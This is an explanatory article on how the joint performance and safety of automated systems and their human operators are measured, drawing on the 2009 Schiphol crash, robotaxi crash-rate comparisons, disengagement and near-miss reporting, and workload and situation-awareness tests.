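# Metrics for automated systems with human operators: measuring safety and human performance

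## What is being measured when people and automation share a task

Engineers, psychologists and regulators use metrics for automated systems with human operators to judge how well and how safely people and machines do a job together. The machine may be an autopilot, the controller of a chemical plant, a hospital alarm, a fleet of robotaxis or an AI agent. The operator is the person who supervises it, acts on its advice or takes over from it. Their joint performance can differ a good deal from what either would achieve alone. Much of the research comes from aviation and process control, where people have worked with automatic controllers for decades.

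This arrangement is usually called supervisory control. Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, take their definition from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The operator programs a computer intermittently and receives information from it continually, while the computer runs the control loop, reading the sensors and driving the machinery. For example, a pilot using an autopilot sets a heading, an altitude and a speed. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The pilot watches and takes back the controls if something looks wrong.

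### One aircraft, three approaches

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had shown −8 feet during the approach. Payload Asia reported that the aircraft was actually at about 1,950 feet. The false reading caused the autothrottle to cut the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The autopilot kept following the glide path, the radio beam that leads down to the runway, and raised the nose to stay on it as the aircraft slowed.

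The same fault had occurred on this aircraft twice in its last eight landings, according to DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash*. Albright (2016), a pilot who writes accident case studies, says both events happened within the preceding 48 hours and that each crew noticed the autothrottle's mode display and the falling airspeed. Those crews overrode the automation and landed safely. What the operators did made much of the difference between those two landings and the fatal crash.

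According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2010), the final report blamed the crash on "a convergence of circumstances". Air traffic controllers had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, and the crew had neglected or dismissed signs that they should abandon the approach. An aircraft that has to lose height needs little power, so idle engines would have looked right for a while. Dekker (2023), in a human factors report on the crash, points out that no cockpit indication uniquely marked the autothrottle's landing mode, and that nothing warned the crew of the altimeter fault. Any measure of the crew's performance on that flight would therefore also have reflected the display and the traffic situation.

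### How much the machine does

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the standard way to describe what a machine contributes to a task. The machine can help at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. On a flight deck, the radio altimeter gathers information. A display analyses information when it works out whether the aircraft is above or below the glide path. A flight director, which shows the pilot what pitch and bank to fly, chooses the action, and the autopilot carries it out. The machine can also do more or less within each stage. When choosing an action, for example, it may list some options, propose one, act unless the operator objects, or act without asking.

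The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does, counting both how far along the stages it reaches and how much it does at each. This measure can only rank systems. A system that chooses and acts ranks above one that only gathers and analyses information, but nobody can say by how much. Some pairs can't be ranked. For example, a machine that makes the whole diagnosis and leaves the treatment to the doctor does more of the diagnosis, but less of the treatment, than a machine that barely helps with diagnosis but suggests a drug.

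Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. A pilot with an autothrottle no longer has to set the power but must know which mode the autothrottle is in, which is a new task. This is one reason a higher degree of automation can help in routine work but leave the operator less able to handle a failure.

### Expected by whom?

Conditions are nominal when the automation works as designed and only expected kinds of events occur. Failures and other abnormal events are off-nominal. A situation is unanticipated when neither the designers nor the test writers had thought of it.

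Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, distinguish events in a similar way, by who is unfamiliar with them. Operators meet some events often and have the skills to handle them. Other events are rare for operators, but designers foresaw them and supplied a procedure or an automatic response. A few are new to everybody, so the operator has to improvise. They argue that designers cannot rule out such events, because the list of events used to design a plant is never exhaustive. It contains representative scenarios that somebody judged likely and severe enough to consider.

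*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) uses a classification that rates an event's severity, frequency and expectedness separately, so an emergency can be rated as expected and an ordinary event as a surprise. Engine failure shows why a separate rating for expectedness is useful. Designers plan for it and crews rehearse it in simulators, yet it still surprises pilots. In *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures* (Cruit, Kochan and colleagues, 2022), 50 airline pilots were asked for the two most surprising events they had experienced as pilots, and the most common answer was failures of aircraft systems, including engines.

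Interviews only record what pilots remember and choose to tell, but simulator studies can show how they respond. Steve Casner of NASA's Ames Research Center and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, gave eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots a set of in-flight emergencies in a simulator. All eighteen responded correctly when the emergencies came in the form they had practised. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. A test that used only the practised forms would have accurately reported that all eighteen pilots could handle them, but that result would have been a poor guide to what happens in the air. Licensing produces roughly this kind of result, since regulations require pilot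 checks to use standardised and therefore fairly predictable scenarios (Landman, 2018).

Like engine failure, the Schiphol fault was an off-nominal event that the manufacturer had anticipated. Albright writes that Boeing knew a faulty radio altimeter could trigger the landing mode in flight, and reasoned that the cockpit had more than enough warnings to alert the crew.

### Five classes of measure

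Pina and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sorted the available measures into five classes. Individual measures depend on the job, but the classes apply across fields. The examples below are from an aircraft's landing approach.

| What the class covers | Pina and colleagues' name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission outcome | Mission effectiveness | Share of approaches that end in a safe landing |
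| Machine behaviour | Autonomous platform behaviour efficiency | How often the altimeter reading is correct |
| Operator behaviour | Human behaviour efficiency | Seconds between the first loss of speed and the pilot's noticing it |
| The operator's mental state | Human behaviour precursors | Whether the pilot, when asked, can name the autothrottle's current mode |
| Collaboration | Collaborative metrics | Whether the pilot's idea of how the autothrottle works is correct |

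The operator's mental state includes workload, the demand a task places on their limited mental capacity, and situation awareness, their perception and understanding of what is happening and expectation of what comes next. Physical states such as fatigue belong to the same class.

Mission outcome is the most popular measure, but Pina and colleagues think it is often not enough to explain why a system performs badly or how to improve it. Their rule of thumb is to take at least one measure from every class, though this leaves open the harder problem of which measure in each class is worth the effort. When they reviewed their laboratory's earlier experiments, they found that they had not followed this rule themselves. They had often measured reaction time and decision accuracy but almost never attention or collaboration, and they admit they had drifted towards measures that were easy to collect.

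Suppose workload is high, attention looks badly divided and situation awareness is low, but the mission outcome is excellent. Pina and colleagues conclude that the system is very robust or, more likely, that the measures are flawed or incomplete. It seems at least as likely that nothing happened during the test that would cause poor awareness to affect the outcome. For example, a pilot who has lost track of the autothrottle's mode can still land well as long as the autothrottle works.

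### What a number stands for

Workload, trust and situation awareness are constructs that nobody can observe directly, so researchers have to choose an observable measure for each. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Pina and colleagues give the example of skin conductance, which might track workload or only stress. In another experiment, they planned to use the time an operator takes to respond to a threat as an indicator of situation awareness, and they acknowledge that this time also varies with workload, skill and strategy.

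Their account of a route-planning tool for planetary exploration shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In a first experiment, a more active form of automation reduced errors and cut the time taken by about 1.3 minutes, but participants answered fewer questions about the situation correctly. In a second experiment, the researchers treated performance with degraded automation as an implicit measure of situation awareness. That is defensible, since people who cannot rely on the machine have to rely on their own understanding. But this measure may not agree with scores on the questions, and because it records how well people coped with degraded automation, it cannot help explain why some coped better than others.

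The results also reversed in the second experiment. The best performers mostly had a display of elevation contours when the tool's cost estimates were accurate, but people whose display showed areas of equal cost did better when the estimates were wrong. Choosing a display based only on the results with accurate estimates would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for when the estimates were wrong. This was also a mild failure, because participants were told that the estimates were inaccurate and didn't have to discover it themselves.

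Measures also differ in whether they track outcomes or leading indicators. An outcome is the result people ultimately care about, such as a crash or a lost aircraft. A leading indicator changes earlier or more often, and gives warning of the outcome. Researchers need leading indicators because bad outcomes are usually too rare to analyse. In another experiment that Pina and colleagues describe, participants supervised simulated drones and had to respond to four course deviations and four late arrivals in each test scenario, under different alarm sounds. Nobody missed a late arrival, and the number of missed deviations did not differ significantly between the sounds, but reaction times did differ.

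That result is useful only if slower reactions eventually lead to more losses. The experiment could not establish this, and Pina and colleagues acknowledge that a late response does not necessarily cause harm. Still, outcome measures can miss problems that come before an accident, as the Schiphol aircraft shows. Its two flights with the faulty altimeter before the crash would both be recorded as safe landings, but a count of unwanted thrust cuts would already have reached two.

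### Why good parts can make a bad whole

Testing the machine and the operator separately and combining the scores can underestimate how often both fail, because the operator's chance of missing a failure depends on the conditions in which it occurs. In an invented example, an autothrottle fails on one approach in 1,000, and pilots in a simulator miss one such failure in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one missed failure in 100,000 approaches. But the second rate has to be the chance that a pilot misses the failure after 999 uneventful approaches, with whatever else is going on when the machine fails. If that chance is one in two, the joint rate is one in 2,000, fifty times as high, and neither separate test would have shown this.

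Automation can worsen performance even when it is working. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Hancock and colleagues suspect that something similar could happen with a resilient pilot in a resilient aircraft if the two work from different models of the situation, but they present this as a gap in the research, not a finding. At Schiphol, the autopilot held the glide path and the autothrottle followed its logic for a height of −8 feet, so testing either one separately would probably have revealed no fault.

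Bainbridge also explains why the operator's chance of missing a failure should rise. She argues that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people easily retrieve only what they use often. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came in a quarter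 to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A sudden failure leaves no time for this, and it tends to happen when the process is behaving abnormally and takes more skill than usual to control.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control. An autopilot did much the same 26 years after Bainbridge's paper, when it raised the aircraft's nose to make up for missing thrust.

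Bainbridge makes this argument in a five-page paper that draws on a handful of studies and leaves open how large the effects are. She does not claim that operators are bound to fail, and she suggests giving them some hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. She also observes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice anyway. The most successful systems may therefore require the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely need to step in. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the same reasoning to office workers who monitor AI agents.

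*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors engineers tend to treat variation in what people do as a liability to be controlled through training, procedures and automation, even though few of those remedies would work without people who adapt. It is easy to build the same view into measurement by counting departures from the expected course of action as errors. The crews on the Turkish Airlines aircraft's two earlier flights did well by overriding the automation, while the crew on its last flight did badly, in part by departing from procedure. A count that ignores what each crew was responding to would classify all three flights the same way.

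## Accident rates, near misses and counts of human intervention

An accident rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of operation in which they were counted. Rates can be used to compare fleets of different sizes, but only if events and exposure mean the same thing for each fleet. Driverless taxis are a good test case because US regulators require every company to report crashes, and one company, Waymo, also publishes its mileage.

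### Counting the same things on both sides

Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts vehicles. Waymo gives an example in its online safety data. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate for vehicles. Using the rate for crashes instead would overstate the robotaxis' crash rate relative to the national one by almost 80%.

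Crash reporting differs even more between robotaxis and human drivers. Until June 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any physical contact, and one company reported a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than roughly $1,000 in damage, and many don't report even those crashes. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. A fair comparison also requires similar roads, because crash rates vary between freeways and city streets and between dense and quiet parts of the same city.

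### Robotaxis against human drivers

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with the reporting problem by reading the reports one by one. Their study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They took federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, merged duplicates and removed incidents that happened off public roads, during manual driving or without a real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22%. Waymo vehicles accounted for 89 of these, and 64 of those had no human driver on board.

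The researchers checked these subjective judgements against police involvement, which appears in the reports for 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They also counted every "maybe" as a crash, which biases the result against Waymo.

The crash rates for human drivers come from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years. They exclude freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate. The rates below are crashed vehicles per million miles.

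| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Pooled figures can mislead when the two groups drive in different places, but adjusting for location changes this one little. Waymo drove about a third of its miles in San Francisco, where the human rate is low, while human drivers drove only an eighth of theirs there. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to about 3.84, and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

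In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was about 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. By the standard exact method for small counts, this is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high, so the result is very weak evidence either way. Waymo's later data covers 21 million miles in Austin and shows 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

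The crash rates for human drivers have weaknesses too. In Phoenix, the number of human crashes barely changed between 2023 and 2024, but the rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55 because the official mileage estimate fell by almost a fifth. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, though their checks suggest the drop did not affect the conclusions.

Crash counts cannot be compared without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. The same reports include 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported to the police and that involved Cruise, a robotaxi company General Motors owned. Cruise had not published the mileage needed to turn them into a rate. The results for Waymo therefore cannot be used to judge its competitors.

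### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo (2026) reported results for a much larger sample, 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Its vehicles had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

Waymo adjusts its benchmark for human drivers by raising the police count of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that go unreported, and by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who made neither adjustment and included Oakland and other surrounding areas, calculated a rate of 1.27.

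Both choices are defensible, but they differ fivefold, so a percentage reduction means little without its benchmark. Undoing the adjustment for unreported crashes would lower Waymo's overall benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.6, and the reduction from 82% to about 74%. Even against Teoh and colleagues' unadjusted human rate of 1.49 for all four cities, Waymo's 0.67 would be 55% lower. That comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because its count includes any alleged injury, however minor. The choice of benchmark therefore changes the size of Waymo's advantage a good deal, but it is hard to find a reasonable benchmark that removes the advantage.

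Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree, and say that beating human crash rates does not by itself make a deployment safe. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Vehicle age is easier to account for. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles in which it had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

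Robotaxis also drive around empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, and 81% of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply because driving empty doesn't lower the count of airbag crashes.

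The comparison still doesn't account for time of day, because the official human mileage is reported as annual averages. This may well favour the human drivers, since driving late at night is generally riskier. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, which suggests that Waymo does more of its driving at night.

### What a record of zero establishes

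Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but that is too few miles to establish much about the fatal crash rate.

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/n.

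After 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper limit on a fleet's rate is 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same study had about 2.2, so the fleet's rate could still be almost three times as high. Human drivers would themselves cover 50 million miles without a fatal crash about one time in three.

For 271 million miles without a fatal crash, the limit would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This example is hypothetical, because companies have reported two deaths in crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one event and 6.3/n after two.

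Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

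This is the best case. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles. To show that a fleet is better than human drivers, the distance needed is

n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

where r₀ is the human rate and r₁ the fleet's true rate. The number 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet better at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the fleet has 20% fewer deaths, the answer is about 11 billion miles. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements need enormous distances. For a 5% improvement, it is 215 billion miles.

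Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a change in their rate can be detected over fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles, which they considered impractical for the test fleets of the time. Waymo has since driven well over that distance and reports a reduction far larger than 20%. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test driving is impractical still holds for deaths, especially if the reduction is modest.

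The death rate for human drivers changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and an automated fleet that stayed at that rate would have been far less safe than human drivers by 2013.

The 3/n rule also helps in judging test requirements. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company may test ordinary cars without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Even if a company covered those miles without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about fifteen times the human rate in the IIHS study. Testing over that distance can reveal gross faults, but the case for safety has to rest mainly on other evidence.

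### Why software changes weaken the record

All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging system, but companies keep updating their software. Suppose a fleet has driven 271 million miles without a fatal crash, the last 10 million of them on a new release. The upper limit is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for the whole record, but 30 for the new release alone. Anyone who applies the lower figure to the new release is assuming that the new software is at least as safe as the old, which is what a test of the new software should establish.

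Waymo defends pooling by arguing that researchers routinely do it for other safety technology, even across manufacturers, and that smaller portions of data would have less statistical power. Most of its miles are also recent, because the fleet has grown quickly. For new releases, Waymo relies on a separate approval process and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to deploy. The pooled record is probably best read as evidence that this process has worked so far. This is useful, but weaker than direct evidence about the software now on the road. California has started asking permit applicants for their software version so that it can track risks by version (California DMV, *Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2025).

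New roads raise the same problem as new software. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its vehicles an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to robotaxis driving through construction zones. The ban is compatible with Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes, because the company's published comparison covers only surface streets.

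### Blocked roads and remote staff

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals. Waymo's vehicles stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

Almost none of this would appear in a crash rate. Waymo correctly points out that its figures include any collision with a stopped Waymo vehicle, but a robotaxi that holds up an ambulance without touching it does not count as a crash. A per-mile average also hides that these stops happened together. The formulas above assume independent events, whereas a power cut affects every vehicle in the area at once, and all of them may need help from the same remote staff. This is a familiar kind of off-nominal event, which a fleet's record on ordinary days does little to predict.

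Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. The state will also penalise them if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026).

Driverless vehicles can still involve human operators. When a Waymo vehicle has difficulty interpreting a situation, it can request information from a remote employee, and the company says this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Waymo's crash rate therefore measures the joint performance of vehicles and remote staff, but it does not show how much the staff contributed or how many vehicles each employee was helping.

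The federal crash reports don't fill this gap. They have a field for the type of operator, and Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo entered "none" for all its driverless crashes, while Cruise entered a remote operator or assistant for all of its own. But Waymo also uses remote assistance, so the difference seems to reflect how each company filled in the form.

### Near misses

Because accidents are rare, researchers may count near misses instead. A common measure is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. For example, if a car travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) is 30 metres behind one travelling at 15 metres per second, it closes the gap at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds.

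Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they are closing. It is useful because it can be compared directly with the time an operator needs to respond. Suppose a driver is 30 metres behind another car and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the gap shrinks to 15 metres. Braking at 5 metres per second squared uses another 10 metres before the speeds match, which leaves 5 metres. With an initial gap of 20 metres, a time to collision of 2 seconds, the same driver would hit the car in front at a relative speed of about 7 metres per second.

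Time to collision assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed. If two cars travel 5 metres apart, both at 30 metres per second, the time to collision is infinite because their closing speed is zero. But the driver behind has almost no chance of avoiding a crash if the car in front brakes hard.

California's 2026 rules use hard braking instead. Companies testing automated cars must report any braking that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and reduces speed by at least 3 metres per second, because automated cars are often hit from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. Waymo's advantage is also smaller in rear-end collisions, where it reports 48% fewer injury crashes, compared with 96% fewer at intersections.

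Under the rule, companies would have to report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less.

Near misses are useful as leading indicators only if they predict crashes, as they probably did at Cruise. Federal regulators investigated the company after complaints that its cars braked hard unnecessarily and that several rear-end collisions had followed. They closed the investigation in 2024 after Cruise recalled the software. Counting hard-braking events would have pointed to the same fault.

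In other cases the link between near misses and crashes could be weak or reversed. Braking hard for a child who runs into the road is good driving, but a car that does this often will record many near misses. A car that fails to detect pedestrians never brakes for them, so its braking record doesn't reveal the fault. Time to collision has the same weakness if it comes from the car's own sensors. To validate a near-miss measure, researchers would have to show that fleets or software versions with more near misses later have more crashes per mile. They would also need to repeat the test after major design changes, since a new system may fail in ways that produce no near misses first.

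### Disengagements

California also counted human interventions directly. Until its rules changed in April 2026, it required companies testing automated cars to report each year how many miles they had driven in autonomous mode, how often that mode had disengaged, and why. A disengagement meant that autonomous mode was deactivated because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take over to operate the car safely.

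People compared companies using a simple score, miles driven per disengagement. Consumer Watchdog's *California DMV’s Request For Clarifications Show The Problems With Self-Driving Testing* put the best score in the 2017 reports at 5,596 miles per disengagement. The advocacy group also complained that reported reasons such as "perception discrepancy" were too vague to show what had gone wrong.

The scores weren't comparable, because companies tested in different places, for different purposes and with different instructions to their drivers. They also didn't have to report tests on private tracks or in other states, so a company could do its difficult testing there. Vehicles in commercial service were exempt too.

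A more basic problem is that the score depends on the operator's caution as well as the car's ability. Suppose two companies each test the same model of car for 100,000 miles and encounter 20 doubtful situations. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are unsure, so they take over 20 times and the company scores 5,000 miles per disengagement. The other tells its drivers to wait until danger is obvious, so they take over 4 times and the company scores 25,000. The second company appears five times better, although its cars are the same and its drivers leave themselves less time to prevent a crash. If companies compete on this score, they have a reason to discourage the early interventions that make testing safer.

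The wording of California's old rule left it unclear which takeovers counted. A takeover had to follow a failure or be necessary for safety, and companies decided what was necessary. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A better count would include only takeovers that prevented something bad. Kalra and Paddock mention that developers can work out afterwards what the car would have done without the driver, though outsiders then have to trust the developer's analysis.

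The DMV dropped disengagement reports because it found they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report miles travelled and crashes under every type of permit. During testing, they must also report each time a test driver took over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. The DMV says stakeholders asked for this narrower measure, partly to avoid reporting routine takeovers.

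The new count penalizes caution much less, but it may omit important interventions. If the software is running normally but misjudges a junction, and the driver prevents a crash, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

Companies must also report immobilisations, in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. They must state how long the vehicle was stuck, whether it blocked emergency services and whether any of the company's other vehicles were stuck at the same time. These reports would cover some of what happened in the San Francisco power cut. But a vehicle that blocks a lane for twenty minutes and then continues on advice from remote staff does not seem to meet the definition. Waymo's vehicles eventually completed their trips that night, so many of the 1,593 stops might not have counted.

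## Workload, situation awareness and attention

Most of an operator's time passes without a crash or takeover. To find out how ready operators are during that time, researchers measure workload, situation awareness and attention. They can ask operators for their own opinion, test what they know, or take measurements from their bodies and eyes. These methods often disagree, and operators' opinions, though the easiest data to collect, are also the easiest to misread.

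### Scoring workload

Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published the best-known workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. The performance scale runs from perfect at 0 to failure at 100, so a high number is bad on all six scales.

In the weighted version, the operator also compares all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it, from zero to five. Here is an invented example for someone supervising a chemical plant during a busy hour.

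| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 860 |

The weighted score is 860 / 15, or about 57. The raw score is the plain average, 270 / 6 = 45. The raw score is lower mainly because it counts physical demand, which this operator considered irrelevant, as much as mental demand. Many researchers use the raw score because it is quicker and usually ranks tasks in a similar order, but one study's raw scores can't be meaningfully compared with another's weighted scores. Neither version has an agreed threshold above which work becomes unsafe.

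A single rating at the end also hides peaks. Fifty minutes at a workload of 20 and ten minutes at 90 average about 32, which looks comfortable, although those ten minutes may be when the operator makes a mistake.

A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity. In the detection response task, common in driving research, a light or vibration comes on every three to five seconds and the driver presses a button. Slow or missed responses suggest that driving is using most of the driver's capacity. This only works if the driver puts driving first, because a driver who neglects the road to press the button will seem to have plenty of spare capacity. In a monitoring job, the secondary task may also keep a bored operator alert, which changes the state it is supposed to measure.

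Physiological signals can be measured without asking operators questions or giving them extra tasks. With mental effort, the heart tends to beat faster and more regularly, and the pupils widen. But pupils respond much more strongly to brightness, and heart rate to exertion and fear, so these signals are as ambiguous as skin conductance.

The three kinds of measure can give conflicting results even when none of them is faulty. An operator who finds a task impossible and gives up on it will probably still rate its demands as high, but will respond faster to the secondary task and may have a slower heart rate. A researcher with only one measure would misunderstand what had happened.

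For automated systems, the ambiguity of low workload ratings matters more than that of high ones, because automation generally lowers workload in routine operation. An operator may give low ratings because they are following the process closely and find it easy, or because they have stopped following it. The questionnaire cannot distinguish these cases, so evaluators also need to test what the operator knows, record where the operator looks or observe what happens when the machine fails.

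### Testing what the operator knows

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, developed the standard test of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in the late 1980s. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions about what the operator has perceived, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation at the freeze, usually allowing some error, such as 10 knots for airspeed. The score for each question is the share of correct answers.

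On an approach like the one at Schiphol, the questions might be how fast the aircraft is flying, which mode the autothrottle is in and whether the speed will fall below its target in the next 20 seconds. A crew that answered nine out of ten questions correctly would score 90%, which would be very misleading if the wrong answer was the autothrottle's mode. Scores for individual questions are therefore more useful than the total, but they can only reveal gaps in awareness that the questions cover.

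Critics object that SAGAT partly tests memory. A competent operator may look up a number when needed instead of remembering it, and so seem unaware of it when the display is blanked. The questions may also prompt operators to watch for particular things in the rest of the session. Endsley reported in 1995 that freezes lasting several minutes did not measurably change how pilots performed afterwards, which answers the concern that freezes are disruptive better than the concern about memory. The method is confined to simulators because a real aircraft cannot be paused in flight.

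Francis Durso and colleagues developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, which leaves the displays on and the task running. The experimenter first asks whether the operator is ready for a question. The time the operator takes to say yes measures workload, and the time taken to answer the question measures awareness. An air traffic controller who is asked which of two aircraft is higher will take longer to answer if they have to search for the information than if they know it or know where to look. Operators who use their displays well therefore score better, but the questions add to their work, and a slow answer may come from a busy operator who understands the situation well.

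Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, examined how awareness and workload relate to recovery from failures. Thirty people performed a simulated complex control task at various levels of automation. The task involved monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The levels differed in whether the human, the computer or both did each part. The automation failed several times during the trials.

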